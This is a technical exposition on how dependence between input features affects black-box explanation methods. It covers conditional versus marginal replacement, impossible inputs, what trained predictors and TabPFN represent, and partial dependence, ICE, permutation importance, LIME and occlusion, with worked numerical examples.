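# Feature dependence and the validity of intervening on inputs when explaining black-box models

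## Predictors, dependent features, and the difference between observing and setting a value

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a rule for predicting one quantity from others, using examples that include the correct answer. The rules that fit best are often too complicated for a person to read, so people try to explain them by changing some of the inputs and recording the output. Anyone with access to the program can do this, but the results are hard to interpret because the properties that the inputs represent depend on one another in the real world. If the inputs describe a person, changing one and leaving the rest alone may produce a description of someone who could not exist.

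### Fitting and querying a predictor

Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe a typical use. Governments in developing countries want to direct cash transfers to poor households, but most people there work informally, and reliable income data are expensive to collect. Periodic surveys of a representative sample record income along with information that is cheaper to collect, such as schooling, family make-up and possessions. A rule fitted to the survey data can estimate income for the many applicants for whom officials have only the cheaper information.

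Write x = (x1, …, xn) for the list of numbers describing one household, and y for its income. The survey supplies N such pairs. Training starts from a family of functions f with adjustable parameters θ and looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ L(y, f(x; θ))

The sum runs over the households in the survey, and the loss L measures how far a prediction is from the truth, for instance by the squared difference. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) set up the problem this way in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, as does most of the field. Training produces one function, the predictor, which has a value at every setting of its inputs, including settings that no household in the survey had.

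A feature is a property of the thing described, such as a household head's years of schooling. An input is the number someone enters into the predictor for that property. The two normally match, and most writers use one word for both. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give them separate symbols because an analyst can change the input without changing the feature.

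Carrillo and colleagues first tried readable models, such as linear regressions and single decision trees. A gradient boosting regressor, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, beat all of them by a substantial margin, so they kept it and looked for a way to explain it as a black box. In this approach, the analyst enters a list of values and reads the output, ignoring everything in between. Sometimes the analyst has no other access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as being able to query a model and observe its outputs but not inspect its weights or intermediate computations, and adds that most current third-party evaluations of AI models have only this access.

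Black-box access is still very useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, and points out that it lets them choose their own inputs and see how a system behaves in situations that may never have arisen. Auditors can't do this with only an archive of past decisions. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) had this limitation in *Variable importance without impossible data*, where they studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They had its predictions for real defendants but couldn't run it on anyone else.

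### Why features depend on one another

Two features are independent when knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other's values where they were. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given that",

P(X2 = x2 | X1 = x1) = P(X2 = x2)

for every pair of values. Capital letters stand for features that vary from case to case, small letters for particular values. When the equation fails for some pair, the features are dependent. Correlation, the most familiar measure of dependence, picks up only the part of it that follows a straight line.

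Dependence often comes from a shared cause. In 1888 Francis Galton measured people's forearms and heads and found that the size of one helps predict the size of the other, even though longer forearms do not make heads grow. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009) quotes Galton's explanation that the variations of the two organs were "partly due to common causes".

One feature can also cause another. Schooling affects what people earn, and therefore what they own, so schooling and possessions rise together in surveys that record both.

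A third source of dependence is definition. A person's date of birth and the survey date determine their age exactly, so an age column adds no information to a table that has both dates. Such links are more common than they sound because people create them when preparing data. Carrillo and colleagues give several examples. Respondents skip some survey questions depending on their earlier answers, so a minor leaves the whole employment section blank. Analysts compute new columns from existing ones. One-hot encoding, a standard technique, spreads a single answer over several columns. For example, a household's region becomes one column per region, with a 1 in the right column and 0 in the others.

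Breaking a dependence between features can produce a rare combination or an impossible one, depending on the source of the dependence. A household head with no schooling and many appliances is unusual, though the country probably has a few, but nobody born last spring can be forty years old. Mase and colleagues grade such combinations as unlikely, physically impossible or logically impossible. The youngest defendant in a data set is extremely unlikely to have the longest arrest record. A patient's systolic blood pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) cannot be lower than the diastolic (the trough), and nobody can finish high school before being born.

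### Observing a value and setting it

When two features are dependent, observing one changes what a person should expect of the other. Setting one need not. Pearl's illustration is a lawn. Wet grass is evidence of rain, so the probability of rain given that we see wet grass is higher than the probability of rain on an ordinary day. If we wet the grass ourselves with a hose, the chance that it rained is whatever it was before. Ordinary probability notation has a symbol only for seeing, the vertical bar, so Pearl added one for doing:

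P(Rain | do(Wet)) = P(Rain)

The same contrast holds for populations. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021), following Pearl, explains that conditioning on X = x describes the people whose value happens to be x, while do(X = x) describes the whole population as it would be if everyone's value were set to x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and get a migraine, each of which has probability 0.9 on days with the deficiency and 0.1 on days without it. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Over a hundred days she eats a banana on about 26 (18 with the deficiency, 8 without). So on a day when we see her eat one, the probability of the deficiency rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is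 about 0.65. If a colleague instead gives her a banana to eat every morning, whatever her state, the banana carries no information about her potassium, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26, its average over all days.

The gap between observing and setting a value can be even wider. *Causal Models* has a noisy link at each step, but *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) covers the limiting case without noise, in which X and Y both copy a hidden cause that equals 1 with probability p. Observing X = 1 then makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p, however small p is.

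Setting a variable, in this technical sense, means overriding its usual causes while leaving the processes that govern the other variables unchanged. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally influence who gets treated, no longer do.

In a world intervention, someone changes a feature of a real person, and any features it affects change too. For example, a scholarship that keeps a girl in school may mean that her household owns a refrigerator twenty years later. Intervening on an input changes only a value given to the predictor. Typing a larger number into the schooling field of a poverty predictor leaves the refrigerator field as it was, because no process connects the two fields. Explaining a predictor by repeatedly intervening on its inputs and recording the outputs is called interventional probing.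 Janzing and colleagues base their case for this practice on the distinction between changing a person and changing a predictor's input.

### Two averages

Suppose an analyst wants to know what a predictor f with two inputs generally outputs across households, not just for one, when the first input is x1. Because f needs both inputs, the usual solution is to try many values of the second and average the outputs. There are two natural ways to weight the outputs in this average.

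The conditional expectation weights each value of the second input by how common it is among cases whose first feature equals x1:

E[f(X) | X1 = x1] = Σ f(x1, x2) · P(X2 = x2 | X1 = x1)

The marginal expectation weights each value by how common it is in the population at large:

E[f(x1, X2)] = Σ f(x1, x2) · P(X2 = x2)

Both sums run over all values x2 and use the same outputs of f, differing only in their weights. The first gives the average prediction among households observed to have x1 years of schooling. The second gives the average prediction after setting every household's schooling to x1 and leaving its possessions unchanged. Filling in missing inputs the first way is called conditional replacement, and the second way is called marginal replacement. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the other common pair of names, "observational" and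 "interventional".

If the two features are independent, P(X2 = x2 | X1 = x1) equals P(X2 = x2), so the two averages use the same weights and are equal. When the features are dependent, the averages can differ widely. Chen and colleagues use a simulated predictor, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, whose three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the second and third features have correlation ρ, the first is independent of both, and the second input is held at 1, the marginal average is 2, because the other two terms average to zero. The conditional average is 2 + 3ρ, because the third feature averages ρ in cases with X2 = 1. At ρ = 0.9 the conditional average is 4.7, and the extra 2.7 comes entirely from the third input, which the analyst never set. Much of the disagreement between the two camps in this literature is over whether that 2.7 belongs in an account of what the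 second input does.

With more than two inputs, marginal replacement can preserve some of the dependences among them. Janzing and colleagues draw the replaced inputs together from their joint distribution, which keeps the dependences among those inputs and breaks only their dependences on the inputs the analyst holds fixed. The two averages therefore agree whenever the fixed group is independent of the replaced group, even if the inputs within each group depend on one another.

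### Cases that could not exist

The data manifold is the region of input space where real cases occur. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it informally as the part where elements look more natural and realistic. It can be much thinner than the surrounding space. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that if n features arise from d underlying quantities with little noise, they must satisfy n − d equations. An input that breaks one of those equations is off-manifold.

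Conditional replacement, done perfectly, never leaves this region. Marginal replacement leaves it easily, and a small example from Mase and colleagues shows what can follow. Take three yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. Seven of the eight possible combinations are equally common, and the eighth, (1, 1, 0), never occurs. The predictor is f = x1 · x2 · (1 − x3), which equals 1 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 everywhere else. It therefore returns 0 for every case that exists. Hold the first input at 1 and average over the other two:

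| Values of x2 and x3 | Output of f with x1 = 1 | Weight, conditional | Weight, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/7 |

The conditional average is 0 and the marginal average is 1/7. They differ because marginal replacement takes the pair (1, 0), which is ordinary for cases whose first feature is 0, and puts it in a case where it cannot occur. In one sense the 1/7 is a fact about the predictor, since f does return 1 at that point, as querying it confirms. But no real case will ever have those feature values, and a second predictor that returned 0 everywhere would give the same output as f on every real case.

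Researchers disagree about what examples like this show. Mase and colleagues think users cannot trust an explanation built on impossible inputs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) accepts that methods which change dependent features independently will extrapolate, meaning they rely on outputs far from the training data, but says they still give insight into the model's mechanism. An income predictor will return a figure for a retired six-year-old, and the question is what we learn about the predictor from its outputs for such impossible cases.

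## Whether a trained predictor represents how its inputs depend on one another

When people say that an income predictor "knows" that schooling and possessions go together, they can mean three things. One is that the predictor stores the dependence, so that someone could learn from the predictor alone, without the survey, what possessions to expect in a household with ten years of schooling. Another is that the dependence shaped the parameters, so that training would have produced different parameter values if the two features had been unrelated. The third is that the predictor uses the dependence while computing its output, for instance to fill in or correct one input from another.

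The two sides of the dispute over interventional probing need different claims from this list. Defenders of marginal replacement object that conditional replacement brings in facts about the population that the predictor does not contain. That objection fails if the predictor stores those facts. Critics who distrust outputs for impossible cases need only the shaping claim. If the parameters depend on which combinations occurred in training, the outputs for all other combinations may be accidents. Some critics also argue that breaking the dependence disrupts how the predictor normally works, which requires the exploitation claim.

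### What training leaves out

The probability of a complete record, inputs and output together, splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) fully describes how the features depend on one another. Generative learners estimate the joint distribution, P(x)P(y | x). Discriminative learners, which include linear and logistic regression, tree ensembles and most neural networks trained on labelled examples, estimate only P(y | x) or some summary of it. With squared loss, that summary is the average output for given inputs, E[Y | X = x], which *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) gives as the usual target of regression.

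Suppose income in two countries equals two units for each year of schooling (x1) plus three for each appliance owned (x2), plus some noise. In one country people with more schooling own more appliances, while in the other the two features are independent. Given enough data, a linear regression learns f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 in both countries, so one cannot infer from f how the features depend on each other.

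The function takes a full list of inputs and returns only an income, so it has no way to output how those inputs depend on one another. It can't return the likely possessions for a given amount of schooling, and its output doesn't show whether a combination of inputs is common, rare or impossible. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) gives a causal diagram of this for medical images. In the diagram, one finding on an X-ray can cause another, but only the pixels have arrows into the predictor's output.

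Explanation methods can't recover relationships that the model doesn't represent. Vowels simulated a system of nine variables and fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks to it. Standard importance measures rated some variables as unimportant even though they were highly correlated with the outcome. He concludes that such measures describe only the fitted model, and that researchers should not use them to learn which variables are associated in the world.

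Some generative learners do keep this information. Linear discriminant analysis, an old method for sorting cases into classes, estimates the average of each feature within each class and a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Within a class, the expected value of the second feature given the first is then

E[X2 | X1 = x1] = μ2 + (σ12 / σ11) · (x1 − μ1)

where μ1 and μ2 are the class averages, σ12 is the covariance of the two features and σ11 is the variance of the first. But the rule that finally classifies a case is a weighted sum of the inputs, the same form that logistic regression fits directly. With 20 inputs the matrix has 210 separate entries and the rule has 21 numbers, so an analyst who can only query the rule cannot reconstruct the matrix. The saved model contains the dependence, and the function that produces the outputs does not.

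A generative model can also get the dependences wrong. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature value is within each class, then multiplies these frequencies. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) points out that naive Bayes approximates the joint probability by ignoring any dependence between the features. An analyst can still use it to compute the probability of X2 given X1, but the result reflects only the dependence that arises because both features are related to the class. It would miss, for example, a link between schooling and possessions among poor households.

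People usually leave P(x) out because they don't need it. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression, a discriminative method, with naive Bayes, a generative one. It finds that logistic regression has lower error once data are plentiful, but that naive Bayes may approach its own, higher error limit with fewer examples.

### Two inputs that are always equal

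Suppose a data set records the same measurement in two columns, so that X1 = X2 in every case, and the output to be predicted is that measurement as well. Consider the predictors

f_a(x1, x2) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

with one predictor for each number a. When both inputs equal t, the output is a·t + (1 − a)·t = t, so all of them have zero loss. Away from the data they disagree. At (3, 5), a combination that never occurs, the predictor with a = 1 returns 3, the one with a = 0 returns 5, the one with a = 1/2 returns 4 and the one with a = −7 returns 19.

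Although these two features depend on each other as tightly as any two can, the learning algorithm determines a, not the data. Among the linear predictors with the smallest loss, minimum-norm least squares selects the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. That sum is a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1/2. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the more general rule behind this. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, forces the weights of a linear model to be a combination of the training inputs. Every training input in this example has the form (t, t), so the two weights must be equal. In a decision tree, by contrast, splitting on either column divides the cases identically, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which column is used.

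Dependence between the inputs shaped the predictor with a = 1/2. If we change the inputs from (4, 4) to (3, 5), its output stays at 4 because the two changes cancel. Srinivas and colleagues show that a linear model trained with weight decay on data confined to a flat subspace always ignores changes at right angles to that subspace. But we can't tell from the two equal weights that the inputs were copies, because training would have produced the same weights from two independent features whose average determines the output.

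The same example matters for importance scores, since a score computed at unequal inputs depends on a.

### Traces in weights and trees

Dependence affects a trained predictor more when a relevant input is missing. In the earlier simulation from Chen and colleagues, the predictor was x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, with a correlation of 0.9 between the second and third features. If that formula generates the output and a new linear predictor is trained on only the first two inputs, its weight on the second will be 2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.7, because the second feature stands in for the third. The 2.7 that the two camps disagreed about earlier is now part of the predictor, and marginal replacement will attribute it to the second input along with the rest of the weight. Chen and colleagues warn that a linear model can depend on a sensitive feature in this way even after its developers have deliberately excluded it.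 An analyst who sees only the 4.7 can't tell how much of it comes from the missing feature.

The training penalty also affects how a predictor divides weight among dependent inputs. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours predictors that use few inputs. For the two identical columns, |a| + |1 − a| equals 1 for every a between 0 and 1, so lasso does not favour sharing the weight between them. Elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours an even split. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response by summing the measurements of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then ranked all the genes by their attributions.

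With lasso, attributions based on marginal replacement recovered fewer of the 40 genes than attributions that also used the correlations among genes. Lasso had dropped many informative genes in favour of others that correlated with them, so the predictor had lost information about the dropped genes. Elastic net spread weight among correlated genes. The patients and their genes were the same in both cases, so the modeller's choice of method partly determines how much of the dependence appears in the weights.

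Decision trees come closer to real storage. A tree divides the input space into regions by a series of yes-or-no splits and returns the average training output in each region. Common software also saves how many training cases reached each point in the tree. Imagine a tree fitted to 100 households that splits first on schooling and then on whether the household owns a refrigerator:

| Group | Households | Own a refrigerator |
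|---|---|---|
| Less schooling | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| More schooling | 40 | 32 (80%) |

The training counts saved in the tree show that refrigerators are eight times as common in the group with more schooling. One version of TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for computing attributions from trees, uses these counts. When it reaches a split on an input whose value it is treating as unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it.

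This works in one direction only. If schooling is known and the refrigerator is not, the algorithm uses the 10% or the 80%, which are the right conditional weights. If the refrigerator is known and schooling is not, the algorithm reaches the schooling split first and weights the branches 60 to 40. But 32 of the 38 households with a refrigerator are in the group with more schooling, so the conditional weights should be 16 to 84. If the tree had split on refrigerators first, the error would occur when schooling is known and the refrigerator is not. At least for a tree this simple, the counts contain enough information about the dependence to correct the error, but the algorithm doesn't combine them in the necessary way.

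The tree also doesn't use the counts to make predictions. Deleting them changes none of its outputs, so an analyst with black-box access cannot see them. As with the covariance matrix in discriminant analysis, the predictor stores the dependence only if "predictor" means the saved file rather than the function it computes.

### What a classifier's gradients contain

Neural networks have no case counts, but some researchers have looked for traces of P(x) in their gradients. The gradient of an output lists how quickly it changes as each input changes slightly. A typical classifier computes a score f_i(x), called a logit, for each class i, and converts the scores into probabilities:

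P(y = i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes j. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the same scores also define a probability density over inputs. If exp(f_i(x)) divided by a constant is the joint density of x and class i, Bayes' rule gives the formula above. On this reading, every such classifier contains a model of what its inputs look like, and the gradient of a class score points towards inputs more typical of the class.

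Training on labels doesn't determine this implicit density, however. Adding any function g(x) to every class score leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged, because g(x) cancels out of the class probabilities, but it can change the density and the gradients arbitrarily. As with the two identical columns, many models fit equally well, and something other than the labels determines which one training produces.

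Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ordinary network's implicit density rated noisy images as more probable than real ones, so it was a bad model of P(x). Its gradients still carried some information about the classes. Starting from random inputs, the researchers followed the gradient of a class score uphill to produce images, then had a separately trained classifier label them. The classifier assigned the intended class to 59% of the images from the ordinary network, though none looked realistic.

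Srinivas and Fleuret then added a training term to make the implicit density worse. The share of recognisable images fell to 16%, while accuracy on real photographs fell only from 78% to 75%. A classifier can evidently lose most of its information about what its inputs look like and still classify almost as well. They conjecture that ordinary training aligns the density with the data by accident, perhaps because the usual optimisation method implicitly favours small gradients.

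Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju later measured more directly how networks behave off the data manifold. They estimated the manifold's local directions for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, and added noise of equal size either along the manifold or at right angles to it. Networks with little or no regularisation changed their outputs more when the noise pushed images off the manifold. As the researchers strengthened a penalty on the size of the gradients, sensitivity off the manifold fell, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Sensitivity along the manifold fell only when the penalty was very strong, and accuracy fell with it.

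The explanation extends the two-column example to curved data and nonlinear networks. A network must respond to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so penalizing that response reduces accuracy. Responding to changes off the manifold doesn't help with any training case, so the penalty can remove that response without reducing accuracy. For someone who probes a network by setting inputs separately, this means that dependence among the inputs has shaped off-manifold outputs much more in some networks than in others, depending on a training setting that has little effect on how well they predict.

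An ideal classifier does not need most of P(x). Srinivas and colleagues prove that its gradient is zero with respect to any part of the input that carries no information about the class. They also stamped a letter "A" onto images of handwritten digits and found that even an ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. A classifier does not need to represent a dependence between two features if that dependence makes no difference to the label.

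### Using one input to check or replace another

A predictor can rely on dependence between its inputs without representing it. Suppose a predictor takes readings from three thermometers in the same room and returns the middle one. This is a sensible rule if thermometers occasionally break, and it works because the working ones agree. When all three read 20, changing any one of them by any amount leaves the output at 20. An analyst who intervenes on one input at a time would find that none of them matters, although together they determine the output completely. Methods that replace several inputs at once would find the effect. Critics who say that breaking dependences disrupts a predictor's normal working are right about this one, but the rule contains no probabilities and can't be used to infer one thermometer's reading from another's.

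Dependence between inputs is more useful to a predictor when some values are missing. Suppose a flexible model is trained on Chen and colleagues' simulated data, with some inputs randomly blanked out and marked as blank. When the second input is 1 and the other two are blank, the model minimizes squared error by returning the conditional average, 4.7. When all the inputs are present, the same model returns x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, so an analyst can find the weights 2 and 3 by querying it. Subtracting 2 from 4.7 and dividing by 3 gives 0.9, the expected value of the third feature when the second is 1. A model trained this way therefore stores some dependence in a form that people can query, but only where it affects the output.

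### Models trained to predict their own inputs

Language models store the dependences among their inputs because that is what their developers train them to learn. Given the beginning of a text, a language model produces probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · … · P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

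A next-word language model predicts each word before taking it as an input, so its own predictions show which words tend to follow "wet".

Something similar now exists for tables of data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of TabPFN, a neural network trained once on about 130 million artificial tables, each produced by a randomly generated causal model. Given a new table in which only some rows have known outputs, the network predicts the missing outputs without further training.

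The network's training loss is discriminative, like that of logistic regression, because it scores only the predictions for the output column. But the developers chose that column at random from the variables in each causal model, so the network can treat any column as the output. Hollmann and colleagues use this to estimate the joint distribution of a whole row. They predict the first feature from random noise, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. They then multiply the probabilities, as in a language model.

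So a user can get the distribution of possessions given schooling from TabPFN. Whether this makes TabPFN an exception to the argument about discriminative training depends on what counts as the predictor. With income as the output column, TabPFN still returns only income. To learn about possessions, the user has to set up a second prediction problem on the same table. Someone with the survey data could do the same with gradient boosting by training a second model, and TabPFN only removes the need for that training. Much of the information TabPFN has about a population is in the table the user supplies.

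TabPFN may also not represent a single joint distribution, which would give a row the same probability regardless of the order of its features. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that the order influences their estimates, and average over 24 orders to reduce the effect. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this sensitivity to order can distort the artificial data TabPFN generates. For example, rain and a garden hose both wet the grass but are otherwise unrelated. If TabPFN generates the grass first, then the rain given the grass, then the hose given both, exact conditional probabilities would keep rain and hose unrelated overall, but small errors in them create a false correlation. In the paper's experiments, the sensitivity to order persisted even at the larger training sizes.

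TabPFN estimates P(x) best on small tables. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared it with a neural spline flow, a network trained specifically to model densities, on four standard data sets. TabPFN was better on all four with 100 or 1,000 rows, on three with 10,000, and on only one with 100,000. In *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026) describe TabPFN's densities as a by-product of training for prediction, slow to compute and sometimes unreliable. They trained a separate network to estimate densities directly.

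There are two reasons to expect TabPFN to use dependence among the inputs even when it is only predicting an output. First, its artificial training tables included missing values, so it could predict better by learning to use one feature in place of another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) relies on this ability, marking features as missing to approximate conditional averages. Second, one causal model generated all the columns of each training table, so the way the inputs vary together can carry information about how the output depends on them, which an ordinary regression cannot use.

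Studies of the network's internals have found less than this might suggest. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied version 2 on 49 classification data sets. Its predictions closely match a weighted vote among the training rows, in which the rows the network treats as most similar to the new case count most. Making those weights equal at one late layer reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. Such a vote needs a measure of similarity between rows, which may or may not reflect how features vary together. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, trained simple models to read quantities from the network's internal activity. When the output was a·b + c, they could recover the product a·b from the middle layers. This is evidence that the network computes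 the output from the inputs in steps, but it doesn't show whether the network represents how a and b relate to each other.

The most direct evidence comes from *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), which trained a second network, the decoder, to predict which features cause which from TabPFN's internal activity. The decoder beat several traditional methods for finding causal structure. It came close to a specialised neural network on one of two accuracy measures, though on the other its scores fell as the number of features grew. TabPFN's middle layers were the most informative. Because TabPFN's activity encodes the entire table, including the dependences between features, the decoder could in principle have inferred the causal structure from the data without any help from TabPFN's training. But it did worse when the researchers gave TabPFN random parameters or retrained it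 to classify badly. TabPFN's training therefore seems to have produced some representation of how features are related, even though nobody trained it to report one. The decoder's design affected the results about as much as TabPFN's training did, and the experiment did not test whether TabPFN uses that representation to make its own predictions.

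## How explanation methods replace input values

Most predictors need a value for every input. An analyst who wants to know what schooling contributes to an income estimate can't leave the schooling field blank, so they have to enter another value and see how the estimate changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that work this way. Each combines a way of replacing inputs, a quantity to record (usually a prediction or a loss), and a way of condensing the results into scores or a short list of inputs. When features are dependent, the most important differences between methods are which inputs they replace and where the new values come from.

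### Setting one input to the same value in every case

Take the predictor f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, where x1 is years of schooling and x2 is the number of appliances, and three households in which the two rise together:

| Household | Schooling | Appliances | Output | Output with schooling set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 11 | 27 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 25 | 33 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 39 | 39 |

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one input changes. The analyst sets input j to the same value z in all N cases, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages:

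PD_j(z) = (1/N) Σ f(z, x_i,−j)

The sum runs over the cases, and x_i,−j stands for the other inputs of case i. The formula estimates the marginal expectation from data. For schooling, the estimate is 33 at z = 12 and 17 at z = 4, so the plot rises by 2 per year, which is the predictor's weight on schooling. Conditional averages would use only households that have z years of schooling. These averages are 39 at z = 12 and 11 at z = 4, a rise of 3.5 per year, because households with an extra year of schooling have, on average, half an appliance more.

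When Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot, which uses marginal replacement, he also considered the conditional average. He objected that it mixes the predictor's use of an input with associations among the inputs. If the predictor is a sum of one term in x_j and another in the remaining inputs, partial dependence recovers the first term up to a constant, but the conditional average generally does not unless the inputs are independent.

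An average can hide a lot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each case,

ICE_i(z) = f(z, x_i,−j)

and called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. Despite the name, ICE does not use conditional replacement, since the other inputs keep their values while the chosen one moves. Each curve passes through one real case, and its other points show outputs for altered versions of that case.

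Goldstein and colleagues simulated an output that rises steeply with one feature when a second feature is positive and falls equally steeply when that second feature is negative. They fitted a gradient boosting model to 1,000 cases. The partial dependence plot was almost flat, while the ICE plot showed one group of rising curves and one of falling curves. The simulated features were independent, so averaging alone made the partial dependence plot almost flat. In Boston house price data, the predicted price tended to rise with the age of the housing in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

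### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a predictor loses when an input stops being informative. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each case receives another case's value for that input, and compares the loss before and after:

VI_j = Σ [L(y_i, f(x_i with input j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

Suppose the three households' incomes equal their original outputs, so the predictor starts with no error. Swapping the schooling of A and C changes the outputs to 27, 25 and 23, and the total squared error rises from 0 to 512. Averaged over all six possible orderings of the column, the rise is 256. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a general formula for linear predictors fitted by least squares. The expected rise is

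2·β_j² · Σ (x_ij − x̄_j)²

where β_j is the weight on input j and x̄_j is its average. For schooling this is 2 × 4 × 32 = 256. The correlation between schooling and appliances does not appear in the formula.

The shuffle has to break the link between schooling and income, because the score measures the value of that link. It also breaks the link between schooling and appliances, which the analyst may not have wanted.

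Breiman introduced the method for forests of decision trees in *Random Forests* (2001). He shuffled each input's values among the cases not used to train each tree and recorded the rise in the error rate. In the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, shuffling one of 16 votes tripled the error in predicting a member's party. A forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one trained on all 16.

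Dependence between inputs made Breiman's diabetes results harder to interpret. The second variable had the highest permutation score, followed by the eighth. But a forest trained on the second variable alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding the eighth reduced it only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked sixth reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that a growing forest picks two identical inputs about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though a modeller who has one gains nothing from the other. A high permutation score therefore shows that the trained forest relies on an input, but not that a retrained forest would need it.

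### Random samples around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by changing many inputs at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate altered versions z of a case x, query the predictor at each, and fit a simple model g to the answers by minimising

Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The weight π_x(z) is larger for samples closer to x. The list z′ contains a 1 for each part of the original that the sample keeps and a 0 for each part it loses. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated models. When g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

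The altered versions are texts with words removed or images with patches greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues removed words to explain the predictions of a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

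Tables need a different procedure, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, reconstruct from the public software:

1. Divide the range of each input into bins, by default four, with equal numbers of training cases in each.
2. For each new sample, pick a bin for every input at random, with all bins equally likely.
3. Draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin, with a mean and variance estimated from the training cases in that bin.
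4. Record a 1 for each input that landed in the same bin as the case under explanation and a 0 for each that did not.
5. Weight the sample by exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of 0s and ν is a width setting, and fit a linear model to the 1s and 0s.

Because this procedure draws every input separately, it removes all dependences between them. Two inputs have 16 pairs of bins, and the sampler draws each pair equally often, even if no training case combines the lowest schooling with the most appliances. The samples are also less local than the name suggests. With ten inputs, a typical sample differs from the original in seven or eight bins, and only the weighting reduces its influence.

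Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for linear predictors, this version of LIME gives coefficients proportional to the predictor's weights. An input the predictor never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But they found misleading artefacts with tree-based predictors, and some width settings can make a coefficient vanish.

Later variants of LIME change the sampler. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists many, including one that replaces words with others of similar meaning so that the altered text still makes sense.

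### Fixed replacement values

The simplest way to replace an input is to pick one value in advance. In occlusion, the analyst overwrites an input, or a patch of an image, with a fixed value r_j and records the drop in the output:

f(x) − f(r_j, x_−j)

The score depends on the replacement value. With household C's schooling set to 0, the output falls from 39 to 15, a drop of 24. With schooling set to the average of 8, the output falls only to 31, a drop of 8. Zero is a natural replacement value for schooling, where it means no schooling, but it makes less sense for blood pressure.

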